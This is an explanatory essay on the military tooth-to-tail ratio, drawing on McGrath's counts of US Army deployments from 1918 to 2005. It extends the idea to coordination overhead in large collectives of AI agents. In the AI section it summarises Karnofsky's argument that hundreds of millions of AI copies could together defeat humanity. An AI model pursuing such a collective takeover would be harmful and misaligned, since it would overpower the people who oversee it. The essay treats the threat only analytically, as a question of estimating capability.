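# Tooth-to-tail ratios: how much of a large army or AI collective goes to support and coordination

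## What the tooth-to-tail ratio measures

The tooth-to-tail ratio compares the number of people in an armed force whose main job is to fight (the tooth) with the number of everyone else (the tail). The tail includes the people who bring up fuel and ammunition, repair vehicles, treat the wounded, run the bases and staff the headquarters. Two armies of equal size can put very different numbers of soldiers into a battle, and the ratio is the usual way to express that difference.

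Suppose a force of 100 people is stationed at a remote post with no support nearby. Twenty-five patrol and shoot. Forty haul food, fuel and ammunition, repair the trucks and nurse the sick. Fifteen run the camp itself, including its huts, generators and pay office. The remaining twenty work in the headquarters, where they plan, give orders, keep records and pass on reports. The tooth is 25 and the tail is 75, so the ratio is 1 to 3 and a quarter of the force fights. The example is hypothetical, but that share is at the low end of the range McGrath (2007) gives in *The Other End of the Spear*, a history of US Army deployments from 1917 to 2005, which put the fighting part of deployed forces since 1941 at between 25 and 39 percent.

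A "high" tooth-to-tail ratio usually means a force with relatively many fighters, but McGrath in one passage uses "higher" for a force with a larger tail. Giving the tooth or the tail as a percentage of the whole force avoids this ambiguity.

### The four categories

McGrath sorts soldiers into four categories, one for the tooth and three for the tail, by what their unit mainly does, whatever its title. Military police who protect convoys in a country with no safe rear area count as combat troops, but those who guard American soldiers awaiting court-martial do not.

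Combat troops are the infantry, tank crews, artillery, air defence, attack helicopter units, combat engineers and special forces. McGrath leaves out the clerks and supply sections inside a combat battalion, so the count of combat troops is lower than the total number of people in combat units.

Logistics troops supply the fighting units directly and also supply one another. They move fuel, food and ammunition, repair weapons and vehicles, evacuate casualties and run the field hospitals. The number an army needs depends heavily on what its fighters carry and drive. A unit with armoured vehicles needs more mechanics and more ammunition trucks than a unit on foot.

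Life support is McGrath's term for the people who run an army's bases and base services. They build and maintain camps, operate the fixed communications, staff the finance and legal offices, organise recreation and print the base newspaper. They give fighters a place to sleep and a working pay system, and they give an army that rotates soldiers through a country for years bases that stay in place as soldiers come and go. McGrath judges that combat units could usually complete their missions without these services.

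Headquarters troops direct other troops or help those who do. They tell fighters where to go, what neighbouring units are doing and when the artillery will fire. McGrath counts the headquarters of every unit above the company (roughly one to two hundred soldiers), including those that direct supply and base units. McGrath places headquarters troops "somewhere in the middle" between combat and support troops but counts them in the tail. In the force of 100, headquarters make up 20 percent, and logistics and life support together make up the 55 percent support share.

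### Why a larger tail is not simply waste

Whether an army gains fighting power by cutting its tail and spending the same payroll on more fighters depends on what the tail does for each fighter. In a rough model, fighting power is the number of fighters, T, multiplied by the effectiveness of each, e.

Suppose the commander of the remote post makes one of the 25 fighters a mechanic. If the extra mechanic keeps enough vehicles running to raise the effectiveness of each of the remaining 24 by more than about 4.2 percent, the post gains fighting strength even though its tooth-to-tail ratio gets worse. In general, the swap helps when e rises by more than a factor of T/(T−1). This condition gets harder to meet as the number of fighters falls. With only five left, the next transfer would have to make the other four more than 25 percent more effective.

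Modern weapons greatly increase the support an army needs. McGrath notes that the M1 tank needs three times as much fuel as the M60 it replaced. An army that adopts the M1 needs more fuel trucks and drivers, so it can become stronger while a smaller fraction of it fights.

A tail that is too small can stop combat units from fighting. In the Modern War Institute's *The Glass Backbone*, Major Jonathan Buckland calls the ratio outdated because it implies that the tail is bureaucratic waste. He cites the German advance on Moscow in 1941, which outran its fuel, ammunition and winter clothing, and the forty-mile Russian column that stalled north of Kyiv in February 2022 because it lacked fuel and repairs and Ukrainian forces were attacking its supply convoys. Supply officers make the same case, as one would expect. In the Army News Service's *Tail as important as tooth in combat, says top logistician*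 (2014), Lieutenant General Raymond Mason, then head of the Army's logistics staff, called it "a risky proposition" just to keep saying "reduce the tail".

These cases show that an army can have too little tail, but not that any particular tail is the right size. McGrath's view of life support suggests that some of it could be cut with little effect on the fighting. The ratio alone is not enough to determine the right size, because it includes T but not e.

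### Support and coordination

The tail does two kinds of work, support and coordination. Support keeps each member of the force running. Even a single soldier on a hill needs food, water, ammunition and sometimes a doctor. Coordination is needed only when there is more than one member. If a second soldier joins the first, the two must settle who watches which side, who sleeps when, and what to do if they lose sight of each other.

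The headquarters share is the nearest measure of coordination in an army, but it is inexact. McGrath's headquarters category includes bands and people who escort visitors, who coordinate nothing. It omits the captains and sergeants who spend much of a battle on the radio, because they sit at or below company level. It also omits the fixed communications units, which McGrath counts as life support. Some of an army's coordination is also part of supporting itself, since a headquarters that directs truck companies exists only because the trucks do.

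Research on AI agents makes finer distinctions. An agent here is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) separates communication, which is passing messages between agents, from coordination, which is directing what they do. In a team with an orchestrator (an agent that assigns work to the others and combines their results), splitting the task and watching progress is coordination, while handing findings back and forth is communication. In a team of equals who debate until they agree, the two are hard to tell apart. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026) adds synchronization and redundant work, such as two agents solving the same sub-problem. The usual name for all of this is "coordination overhead", which covers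 dividing the work, exchanging information, waiting, merging and checking, but not doing the task itself.

### Why the question arises for AI

An AI collective is a group of AI agents, often copies of one model, that work towards a common goal. Copies share the same trained weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds, but each has seen different things since it started running. Some collectives are already ordinary products. *Swarm (/swarm)*, Google's manual page for a feature of its Antigravity coding tool, describes named agents that split a task, work in parallel and post to a shared message board while a verifier checks what they produce. *It's the Agents, Stupid!* (Davenport, 2026) mentions a recent case in which OpenAI set about 10,000 agents, roughly the number of soldiers in an army division, on a single problem.

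The military terms mostly carry over to AI collectives. The tooth is the computing that does the task itself, and the tail includes splitting up the task, running the message board and verifying the results. Support carries over less well, since software needs chips and electricity but no food or field hospitals. The more interesting question is therefore what share of a very large collective would go to coordination.

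The tooth-to-tail ratio matters because arguments that many copies of one AI system would be powerful usually multiply the number of copies by what one copy can do. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* describes millions of instances of a model, each 10 to 100 times as fast as a human, and calls them a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, estimates that the computing power used to train the first human-level system could then run several hundred million copies for about a year. That is more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves. Karnofsky argues that such a population would be dangerous even if no copy were smarter than a person, because the danger comes from total numbers and resources.

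Karnofsky explicitly assumes that the systems coordinate with each other, and Amodei writes that the copies could collaborate the way humans would. But when humans collaborate in large numbers, they assign some people to headquarters. If the copies worked together the same way, multiplying their number by their ability would overstate the collective's strength, as it does for an army. Estimating that strength would require some idea of how much of their capacity goes to coordination.

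Estimates of the number of AI workers depend on how many tokens count as a day's work. (A token is the unit of text that a language model reads or writes, a word or part of one.) Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5, a model from 2025, produced about 19 trillion tokens in a day. It divides this by the number of tokens in one human working day, which it calculates in two ways. A person thinking at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 240,000 tokens, which gives 80 million workers. GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and a million tokens for a software task that takes a person an hour, which gives between 2.4 and 24 million. Combining the two methods gives a median of 7 million digital workers, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

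Epoch AI deducts nothing for coordination. If all 7 million worked on one project and spent three quarters of their tokens on coordinating, they would do the work of 1.75 million. This deduction would be wrong for most of what the model does today, because copies answering separate questions don't need to coordinate. The fourfold reduction is also small compared with an interval whose upper end is 750 times its lower end. A constant discount therefore changes such arguments little, but one that increased with the collective's size would change them a great deal. If overhead took half of a collective of a thousand copies and 99 percent of a collective of a million, a thousandfold increase in copies would bring only a twentyfold increase in work done.

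Writers on AI progress disagree about this point. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that a million AI researchers help only so far as they can plan work that doesn't overlap, learn from each other's results and fit their work together. In Trammell's model, useful research effort is set by the number of researchers or by the means of dividing and recombining their work, whichever is scarcer. Trammell allows that AI copies may be much easier to coordinate than people, and Dwarkesh, in *What fully automated firms will look like*, expects almost no miscommunication between them. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, doubts that large swarms will bring dramatic gains in ability. Trammell also points out that some steps must wait for earlier ones to finish, a delay that neither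 a larger team nor better coordination can remove.

### Ratio, share and overhead

Writers measure the size of the tail in three ways, and the same force can look modest or alarming depending on which they use. Armies quote the ratio of tooth to tail. Historians and budget officers often quote the tail's share of the whole. Computer scientists quote overhead, the extra work as a percentage of the work itself.

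A tooth-to-tail ratio of 1 to r means the tail is r/(1+r) of the total, so at 1 to 3 the tail is 3/4, or 75 percent. Overhead is r written as a percentage, so a ratio of 1 to 3 is 300 percent overhead, and at 100 percent overhead the tail is half of the total. A tail share of s corresponds to an overhead of s/(1−s).

| Ratio | Tail's share of the total | Overhead on the work itself | Useful work per 100 units of effort |
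|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 0.25 | 20% | 25% | 80 |
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 100% | 50 |
| 1 to 3 | 75% | 300% | 25 |
| 1 to 9 | 90% | 900% | 10 |
| 1 to 99 | 99% | 9,900% | 1 |

When support already takes up a large share of the total, even a small increase in that share can remove much of the remaining useful work. Raising the support share from 75 to 90 percent cuts useful work to two fifths of what it was, a larger proportional drop than the halving caused by going from 50 to 75 percent.

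The ratio also depends on the unit of measurement. Armies count people, but a headcount can miss support work done by combat troops. McGrath describes a practice that soldiers call taking people "out of hide", in which a combat unit assigns some of its own fighters to other duties while the books still list them as combat troops. In an AI collective, nearly every copy does some support work while being counted as a worker on the task. If a hundred copies all do the task but each spends 40 of every 100 tokens reading and answering messages from the others, the tail is zero by headcount and 40 percent by tokens. Token counts miss time spent waiting, because an idle copy writes nothing. Wu and colleagues built a team in which specialist agents work through a central coordinator, and it used about as many tokens as rival designs but took longer to finish.

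Kim and colleagues take the number of reasoning turns a team uses, subtract the turns a single agent uses on the same kind of task, and divide by the single agent's turns. For teams under an orchestrator the result was 285 percent, which is a tooth-to-tail ratio of 1 to 2.85. The tail's share is 2.85/3.85, or 74 percent, which would put such a team about level with the force of 100 at its remote post. The comparison is rough because it treats the single agent's turns as the work itself and all the extra turns as tail, though a team may use some of them to do the work better. Teams under an orchestrator scored 81 percent higher than single agents on a test of financial analysis, but 50 percent lower on a planning game set in Minecraft, so there the extra turns were a tail that brought no gain in score.

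## Whom to count, and what the US Army's record shows

An army's records list units and their strengths but don't label anyone "tooth" or "tail", so anyone who wants a ratio has to sort the people first. The choice of sorting rules can affect the ratio more than ninety years of change in the army itself. Readers can check this with McGrath's study, published by the US Army's Combat Studies Institute in 2007, which includes enough of the underlying numbers to recalculate the ratio under other rules.

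### Whole divisions or single units

The quickest method is to count divisions. A division is a formation of roughly ten to thirty thousand soldiers, and the US Army planned its wars around divisions for most of the twentieth century. Dividing the Army's total strength by its number of divisions gives the division slice, the number of people needed to keep one division in the field. For 1945, McGrath counts 6,042,277 soldiers and 89 divisions, which gives a slice of about 67,900. A standard division had 13,800 soldiers, so about 20 percent of the Army served in divisions.

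This calculation takes three numbers and almost no judgement, but every division includes its own mechanics, clerks and medics, and many fighters serve outside the divisions. Lieutenant General Lesley McNair, who organised the Army's ground troops during the war, deliberately kept the divisions lean and held many artillery, anti-aircraft and tank destroyer battalions in a pool, from which commanders borrowed them as needed. Counting only the divisions leaves out this pool, which makes the tooth look smaller. McGrath sorted the force in Europe by what each unit did and classed 39 percent of it as combat troops.

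By 1991, counting divisions overstated the Army's combat share instead of understating it. Divisions held 44 percent of the active Army, the highest proportion since the First World War, but only about half the soldiers in an armored division were combat troops, and combat troops made up 30 percent of the force sent to the Gulf that year. Between 1945 and 1991, the share of the Army in divisions more than doubled, while the combat share of its deployed forces fell by almost a quarter.

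For these reasons McGrath treats the count by function as the more precise of the two. It starts from an order of battle, the list of units in a theatre (the region where a war is fought). It assigns each whole company to one category and splits larger units into their combat, supply and headquarters parts. The work is slow and some of the classifications are debatable, but the method counts the people the ratio is supposed to describe.

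### Staffs inside combat units

If every soldier in a combat battalion counts as tooth, including those in its staff and supply sections, then 65 percent of the American force in France in November 1918 were combat troops. McGrath excludes the staff and supply soldiers inside the divisions, which lowers the share to 53 percent.

The counting rule matters more for modern divisions. In the late 1970s Army planners designed a new division with 77.5 percent combat troops and 9.7 percent headquarters. They counted only the headquarters companies of the division and its brigades, plus the signal battalion, as headquarters, and they counted every combat battalion's staff and supply sections as combat troops. By McGrath's rules, the armored division that resulted in 1986 was 49 percent combat troops and 25 percent headquarters. The difference in definitions probably explains most of the gap, but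 not all of it, because the Army also changed the design several times along the way.

In 1974 Congress counted combat battalions as tooth and the headquarters above them as tail, even when those headquarters commanded fighting units. McGrath's stricter rule is better for measuring coordination, because the job of a battalion staff, like that of a division staff, is to direct others.

### One force, counted six ways

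In January 2005, nearly two years after the invasion, the US Army had 135,000 soldiers in Iraq. Units equivalent to four divisions made up 51 percent of them. McGrath sorts the same soldiers by function and counts 53,768 combat troops, or 40 percent, about the same share as in Europe in 1945.

That 40 percent leaves out two large groups that mostly did support work. About 30,000 more soldiers served at a base across the border in Kuwait, and only 9 percent of them were combat troops. About 58,000 civilians worked in Iraq for private contractors, and McGrath assigns 30,000 of them to logistics and 28,000 to life support. Counting the contractors lowers the combat share to 28 percent, and counting the troops in Kuwait as well lowers it to 25 percent. Lake (2012), in *Technology, Qualitative Superiority, and the Overstretched American Military*, calls the 40 percent an artefact of basing troops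 in Kuwait and using contractors.

| What the count covers | Total | Tooth | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers in Iraq, counting whole divisions | 135,000 | 68,416 | 51% |
| Soldiers in Iraq, by function | 135,000 | 53,768 | 40% |
| Soldiers in Iraq and Kuwait | 165,000 | 56,459 | 34% |
| Soldiers in Iraq, with contractors | 193,000 | 53,768 | 28% |
| Soldiers in Iraq and Kuwait, with contractors | 223,000 | 56,459 | 25% |
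| The whole active Army | 468,578 | 53,768 | 11% |

The 34 percent in the third row follows from McGrath's numbers but does not appear in the study. The last row divides the combat troops in Iraq by everyone in the active Army, wherever they served, which is a poor measure for reasons explained below.

The number of contractors is the least certain input. McGrath took the 58,000 from his own earlier study and noted that estimates varied. He also counted all contractors outside logistics as life support, although some of them certainly worked in headquarters or supported the Iraqi forces. Lake refers to 113,000 security and logistics contractors in Iraq. Using that number instead of 58,000 would lower the combat share of the whole effort to about 20 percent, but the larger figure includes security guards, who are hard to classify as tail, and may come from a later year of the war.

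The Army would also need more than one soldier to replace each contractor, because it rotates its troops through a war and needs others at home, resting and training for their turn. Lake estimates that replacing the 113,000 contractors would have taken more than 250,000 additional troops. By that estimate, a count of the people present in Iraq understates how many soldiers the Army would have needed to do its own support work.

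Soldiers taken "out of hide" are harder to count, because the records still list them as combat troops. McGrath finds two combat brigades in Iraq that the Army kept almost permanently guarding large bases and the convoys between them. If each had roughly as many fighters as the brigades the Army designed in 2004 (between 1,600 and 2,500), moving both into the tail would lower the combat share from 40 percent to 36 or 37. But they may not belong there, since McGrath counts convoy protection as combat.

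Soldiers can also move from tail to tooth. After the Battle of the Bulge in December 1944, the Army in Europe ran short of infantry, and its supply command gave each of its units a quota of men to hand over. The theatre headquarters then let nearly all enlisted men in noncombat units transfer to the infantry. McGrath concludes that the Army had underestimated losses in the tooth and had to draw on "apparently redundant assets in the tail".

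The table's best figure for how much labour supports each fighter is 25 percent, because it includes contractors. The 34 percent figure is the one comparable with McGrath's figures for Korea and Vietnam, which count soldiers and include any nearby base.

### The theatres side by side

McGrath applied the count by function to seven forces dating from 1918 to 2005. The shares below are percentages of everyone counted. The last column shows where the records do not separate life support from logistics. The figures for 1918 and the first Iraq row include corrections to misprints, which the next part explains.

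| Force | People counted | Combat | Headquarters | Logistics and life support | Life support alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, November 1918 | 1,866,184 | 53 | 8 | 39 | not separate |
| Europe, April 1945 | 2,156,739 | 39 | 16 | 45 | not separate |
| Korea and Japan, July 1953 | 354,819 | 33 | 24 | 43 | 6 |
| Vietnam, April 1968 | 324,030 | 35 | 30 | 35 | 12 |
| West Germany, March 1974 | 186,719 | 27 | 38 | 35 | not separate |
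| Gulf, March 1991 | 333,565 | 30 | 28 | 42 | not separate |
| Iraq, January 2005 | 135,000 | 40 | 24 | 36 | not separate |
| Iraq and Kuwait with contractors, 2005 | 223,000 | 25 | 18 | 57 | 13 |

Since 1945, roughly a third of each force has fought and a quarter has worked in headquarters, while the rest has worked in supply, repair, medical care and bases. McGrath puts the average combat share at 32.5 percent and the headquarters share at 24.5 percent. These are midpoints between the highest and lowest values, scaled so that all the categories add up to 100. An ordinary average of the six forces from 1945 on, using the last row for Iraq, gives 31.5 percent for combat and just under 26 percent for headquarters.

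McGrath describes a steady decline in the headquarters share after 1974, from 38 percent to 28 and then to 18. The last figure is low partly because the total includes 58,000 contractors, none of whom are counted as headquarters. Among soldiers alone, in Iraq and Kuwait together, the headquarters share was 24 percent, the same as in Korea.

### What happened between the rows

The combat share changed most between the two world wars, falling from 53 to 39 percent. McGrath attributes the drop to the move from marching infantry and horses to trucks and tanks. In 1918 the Army also arrived in a France where its allies had already built the ports, depots and railways it needed, while in 1944 it landed on a defended coast and had to bring much of its support with it.

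The classification of engineers affects this drop more than either explanation does. In 1918 the Army had 241,613 engineers in France outside the divisions. Some of them maintained the railways, which is logistics work, but McGrath could not tell how many and counted the entire group as tooth. If all of them were counted as tail, the combat share for 1918 would be 40 percent, and it would have barely changed by 1945. The real fall could therefore be anywhere from about one to fourteen percentage points.

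The Army fought in Korea with much the same equipment and organisation it had used in Europe a few years earlier. Combat troops made up 42 percent of its soldiers on the peninsula, a higher share than in 1945. But the Army kept another 78,000 people in Japan to supply them, and including those people lowers the share to 33 percent. Leaving them out would overstate the combat share, as would leaving out the similar support force in Kuwait fifty years later.

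McGrath counts roughly 113,000 fighters in the Army's force of 324,000 in Vietnam in April 1968. That is 35 percent, or about 1.8 other soldiers for each fighter, and a slightly larger share than in Korea. The seven divisions in the country had about 68,000 of the fighters, and the rest served in separate brigades, artillery and helicopter units or advised South Vietnamese combat units. Commentators have often claimed that ten soldiers supported each one who fought, and the retired colonel David Hackworth put it at eleven, but even at ten the force would have had fewer than 30,000 fighters.

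The US Army force in West Germany in 1974 had the smallest combat share of any uniformed force in the table, at 27 percent. The Army had been there since 1945 and was guarding a border in peacetime. Many soldiers had their families with them, in housing the Army had to run. Congress thought the force had too many support troops and far too many headquarters, while the Soviet Union was adding tank divisions on the other side of the border.

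Senator Sam Nunn of Georgia sponsored an amendment that ordered a cut of 18,000 noncombat posts in Europe within two years, 12,175 of them in the Army. The services could either give the posts up or replace them with combat posts. Giving them up would have raised the combat share in Germany from 27 to 29 percent by shrinking the total. The Army chose to replace them, which would raise the share to 34 percent, and sent over two extra combat brigades, at first on six-month tours without families. McGrath calls 29 to 34 percent the only minimum ratio that anyone has publicly prescribed in modern times, but the provision as quoted sets only a number of posts, from which the percentages are calculated.

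The amendment also put pressure on the Army as a whole. Between 1974 and 1976 it grew from 13.5 divisions to 16 with almost the same number of soldiers, raising the share who served in divisions from 28 to 34 percent. Much of this change came from moving supply and combat units into the reserves, where they no longer counted toward the active Army's strength, though the divisions would still have needed them in a war. In 1980 General Edward Meyer, the Army's chief of staff, called the service "hollow", meaning that it lacked equipment, people and modern weapons.

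The Army sent seven divisions to the Gulf in 1990 and 1991 and had to add a great deal of support to them. Divisions made up 44 percent of the active Army but only 36 percent of the force in the Gulf. Planners expected heavy casualties and sent many medical units, which helped push logistics and life support to 42 percent.

In Iraq, contractors did jobs that soldiers had done in earlier wars, so the last figure in the series is hard to compare with the others. McGrath finds that the combat share has fallen by about 2.16 percentage points from one campaign to the next since 1945, but this trend depends heavily on the figure used for Iraq. A straight line fitted to the six forces from 1945 on falls by about 2.5 points per campaign if Iraq is 25 percent. It falls by about 1.2 points if Iraq is 34 percent, the share for soldiers in Iraq and Kuwait, and most of that smaller decline comes from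 the high starting value in 1945.

In the wars in Korea, Vietnam, the Gulf and Iraq, combat troops made up 33, 35, 30 and 34 percent of soldiers, and headquarters troops made up 24, 30, 28 and 24 percent. Neither share shows much of a trend. The part of the tail that clearly grew was outside the uniformed force, but it had existed earlier. West German firms and workers, for example, did a good deal of the support work for the 1974 garrison, and that year's count leaves them out.

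### Misprints in the source

McGrath's study is still the standard reference, and other writers copy its numbers, but some of those numbers are wrong or inconsistent. For 1918, the table of theatres gives 782,262 logistics troops, and a second table in the same appendix gives 128,262. Only 728,262 makes the categories add up to the force's total of 1,866,184 and matches the printed share of 39 percent. The total for the Gulf in 1991 should be 333,565, but one table has it 1,000 lower. The logistics share for Iraq is printed as 33 percent but works out to 36. The combat share for Vietnam is 33, 35 or 36 percent depending on the page, and the four Vietnam categories add up to about 1,300 more people than the total.

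These slips move a share by three points at most. Mistakes in the written ratios matter more. The text gives Iraq's 40 percent as 1 to 2.5, the Gulf's 30 percent as 1 to 3.3, and Korea's 33 percent as 1 to 3. In each case the second number is the whole force divided by the fighters, when it should be the tail divided by the fighters. The correct ratios are 1 to 1.5, 1 to 2.3 and 1 to 2.1. The study correctly gives the 25 percent for Iraq with contractors as 1 to 3. The printed ratios therefore make Korea's tail look the same size as Iraq's with contractors, when it was about two thirds as large per fighter.

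### Why the whole-Army series misleads

McGrath also divides the combat troops in each theatre by the strength of the entire Army. The shares are 28 percent in 1918, 19 percent in 1945, between 6.5 and 7.5 percent in 1953, 1968 and 1974, 17 percent in 1991 and 11 percent in 2005. Taken at face value, the 1974 figure would mean that the Army had about fourteen people in support for every one who fought.

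The ratio divides the fighters in the one theatre under study by everyone in the Army, so a tank crew in Texas in 1974 counts as tail because it was not in Germany. McGrath acknowledges this and calls the figures slightly skewed, which seems too mild. In 1974 four of the Army's 13.5 divisions were in Germany. If each of the others had 6,710 combat troops, as that year's armored division did, the Army-wide share would be about 15 percent, more than twice the printed one. This estimate still leaves out fighters who served outside divisions.

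The share of the Army in the theatre also differs from year to year, so changes in the series reflect deployments more than changes in the Army's composition. In 1918 nearly all the Army's fighting took place in France. For 1945 McGrath scales the Army down to 72 percent, because 72 percent of the divisions went to Europe, but he makes no similar adjustment for Korea, Vietnam or Germany. In 1991 the numerator includes mobilised reservists and the denominator does not. The 1918 figure uses a total of 3.5 million soldiers, while the division slice for the same year uses 2.4 million. With the smaller total, the 1918 share would be 41 percent.

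Combat troops at home also help sustain a deployment. Lake cites a rule of thumb that a volunteer army needs two units at home for each one abroad, so a long deployment of 175,000 to 200,000 troops takes 525,000 to 600,000 people to sustain. Counting the units at home as tail makes an army that rotates its soldiers appear to have a much smaller share of fighters than one that sends everybody at once. Lake estimates that about 25 percent of the Army and Marine Corps together are combat forces, more than double the 11 percent for 2005. A large part of the difference must be combat troops who were not in Iraq at the time.

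### Counts since 2007

Later figures mostly cover all the armed services and sort people by specialty. Gansler and Lucyshyn's *Improving the DoD's Tooth-to-Tail Ratio* (2014) reports that 17 percent of the 1,459,409 people on active duty in 2011 had combat specialties. Lake gives 16 percent, and adds that the services had about 71,000 infantry in 2003 and 2004, around 5 percent of everyone in uniform.

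Neither percentage continues the theatre series, because both include the Navy and the Air Force, where few people have combat jobs. Sorting by trade also classifies some people differently from sorting by unit. An infantry sergeant who teaches recruits counts as tooth by trade but as tail by function. Gansler and Lucyshyn note that their figure omits civilians and contractors, most of whom do support work, so the combat share of everyone the Department of Defense pays would be even lower.

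Lake calculates that with 16 percent of the armed forces in combat jobs, adding 100,000 people would put only about 16,000 more in those jobs. Cutting support needs by 2 percent of the force and moving those people to combat jobs would add nearly 30,000 without hiring anybody. This assumes that the force can do without the support, which critics of the Nunn cuts disputed.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates costs for the US Congress, instead assigns to each major combat unit the units that support it and a share of administration and overhead, so the whole tail is divided among the combat units (CBO 2021). CBO's *The U.S. Military's Force Structure* (2016) estimated that an armored brigade cost $500 million a year to operate by itself and about $2.6 billion with its support and overhead, or $4.20 of support and overhead for each dollar spent on the brigade itself. CBO's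 current online tool uses the same division into direct, indirect and overhead personnel, averaged over fiscal years 2025 to 2029.

Costs like these follow the number of people fairly closely, since pay is a large part of them. But the $1 to $4.20 ratio compares the brigade with everything else, and a brigade has its own tail. McGrath found that 43 percent of the soldiers in the heavy brigade the Army designed in 2004 were combat troops, so the fighters would account for about 8 percent of the full cost. That share is a lower bound, because some of the supporting units also fight and because the overhead includes recruiting and basic training, which no count of troops in a theatre includes.

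*The State of the US Army* (Hooker 2026), a critique by a retired colonel, says that divisions and brigades have about one combat soldier for each support soldier and that the ratio for the Army as a whole is closer to 1 to 4. The first ratio agrees with McGrath, whose combat shares for recent divisions and brigades run from 43 to 52 percent. The second is not based on a count of the Army of 2026. Hooker's endnote for it cites a page of McGrath on which the lowest combat share is 25 percent, or 1 to 3, and that figure describes Iraq with contractors included. A ratio of 1 to 4, or 20 percent combat, is still plausible for the whole Army, and lies between the 15 percent estimated above for 1974 and Lake's 25 percent for soldiers and marines.

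Today's US Army is smaller than its predecessors and is cutting combat units. Hooker puts the active force at 454,000 in 2026, against an authorised 485,000 in 2022. In 2024 the Army removed the anti-tank companies from its light infantry battalions and the cavalry squadrons from their brigades. The restructuring that the Pentagon ordered in 2025 would also halve the number of attack helicopters in each division.

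The Army is also turning most of its infantry brigades into "mobile brigades". According to *Who Consolidates Gains?* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), the old brigade has about 4,500 soldiers and the new one about 1,900, with drones and sensors meant to make up for the difference. The article argues that they can't, because troops have to hold ground after a battle and protect the people who live there. It does not say how many of the 1,900 are in combat roles and how many are in support.

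By a rough version of the old division count, the Army now has fewer brigades for its size than McGrath expected in 2007. He expected 48 active brigades in an Army of 500,000, or one for about every 10,400 soldiers. Hooker counts 31 in 2026, or one for about every 14,600. If all 31 had 4,500 soldiers, they would make up 31 percent of the Army. If the 14 light infantry brigades all shrank to 1,900, that share would fall to 23 percent, not far above the 20 percent of 1945.

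As in 1945, some of the fall would come from where the Army keeps its fighters. It has already moved the artillery battalions that support the brigades back under the divisions, and gunners are combat troops in either place. If the Army moves the other soldiers from the old brigades to division-level combat units, the combat share will hardly change. If it cuts their posts but keeps its headquarters and schools at their present size, the share will fall, even if the new brigades have a higher proportion of fighters than the old ones.

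## Whether size or equipment made the tail grow

The American record offers little evidence for the common explanation that modern armies have large tails because bigger forces need proportionally more support and direction. If that were true, an army with ten times as many soldiers would have less than ten times as many fighters, and other very large collectives might face the same loss. The usual rival explanation is that modern soldiers use heavier equipment. The record supports this only in part, because headquarters grew more than supply did.

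### Force size in the American record

The two largest forces in McGrath's series, those of 1918 and 1945, had the lowest headquarters shares, at 8 and 16 percent. The smallest of the Cold War forces, the West German garrison of 1974, had the highest, at 38 percent. Across all seven forces, counting the soldiers in Iraq and Kuwait as the 2005 force, the correlation between headquarters share and the logarithm of force size is about −0.84, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

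Seven cases over ninety years can't settle the matter, because the two largest forces were also the two earliest. Staffs grew for much of the century as armies added specialised units and the communications to direct them, so the headquarters share was low in the world wars partly because of their dates. This makes size look more helpful than it was. The headquarters share doubled between 1918 and 1945, though the two forces differed in size by only 16 percent. Among the five forces from 1953 on, the correlation with size weakens to about −0.27, which means very little with five cases. The 1974 garrison adds to the bias, since it kept the staffs of a field army and two corps ready for a war in which reinforcements would arrive.

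A fairer test compares a small formation with a large one in the same period. McGrath's counts allow this because he used the same rules to classify soldiers in a typical division and in the whole force.

| Period | People in a division | Headquarters share | People in the whole force | Headquarters share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, 1918 | 28,100 | 7% | 1,866,000 | 8% |
| Europe, 1945 (infantry division) | 14,000 | 18% | 2,157,000 | 16% |
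| Korea and Japan, 1953 | 20,000 | 20% | 355,000 | 24% |
| Vietnam, 1968 | 16,900 | 31% | 324,000 | 30% |
| West Germany, 1974 (armored division) | 15,100 | 35% | 187,000 | 38% |
| Gulf, 1991 (armored division, 1986 design) | 17,000 | 25% | 334,000 | 28% |

The whole force was between 12 and 154 times as large as the division, but its headquarters share was always within four percentage points of the division's and averaged only about one point higher. Over the same years the division's own share ranged from 7 to 35 percent, so the date mattered far more than the size of the force. The test is imperfect because a division relies on the larger force for much of its supply. The supply units outside the division may need fewer headquarters staff per soldier, which would hide the extra staff in the higher layers of command.

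One comparison from 2004 does favour the claim about size. In the Army's new design, headquarters made up 24 percent of a heavy brigade of 3,735 soldiers and 32 percent of a division of about 22,000 built around four such brigades. But the division also had more kinds of units to direct, with separate brigades for artillery, aviation, reconnaissance and supply, each with its own staff.

The Army's figures for 30 June 1945 allow a similar test for supply and services. The force in Europe had 61 divisions and nearly ten times as many people as the force in the Mediterranean, which had seven divisions. Supply and service troops made up 44 percent of the force in Europe and 45 percent of the force in the Mediterranean. They made up 42 percent in the Southwest Pacific, which had 15 divisions, and 41 percent in the Central Pacific, which had six. The four forces had broadly the same equipment,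 and the support share hardly changed with size.

Combat arms made up between 37 and 42 percent of three of the forces but only 26 percent in the Central Pacific, where an unusually large number of troops served in combat support, the units that assist fighters directly but are not counted as fighters. That force was one of the two smallest, but it was also spread over widely separated islands, which may have mattered more than its size.

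Some kinds of support might shrink as a share of a force as it grows. The military blog Defense and Freedom (2016) notes that building a bridge takes about the same effort whether one tank battalion or ten will cross it, and that an army of any size needs enough jammers to blind a distant radar aircraft. A larger force spreads this support over more fighters. This works for bridges only if the extra battalions use the same one, and an army advancing on ten roads may need ten bridges.

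### What equipment changed

As the US Army motorized between 1918 and 1945, its combat share fell by 14 percentage points. Headquarters gained eight of those points, and logistics and life support together gained six, though one would expect most to have gone to drivers, mechanics and fuel handlers. McGrath calls it ironic that motorization affected logistics the least.

Even the gain of six points is doubtful, because McGrath counted engineers in France as combat troops. If all of them were counted as logistics instead, the share of logistics and life support would have been 52 percent in 1918 and seven points lower in 1945. Supply and repair troops made up 14 percent of the infantry division in both years.

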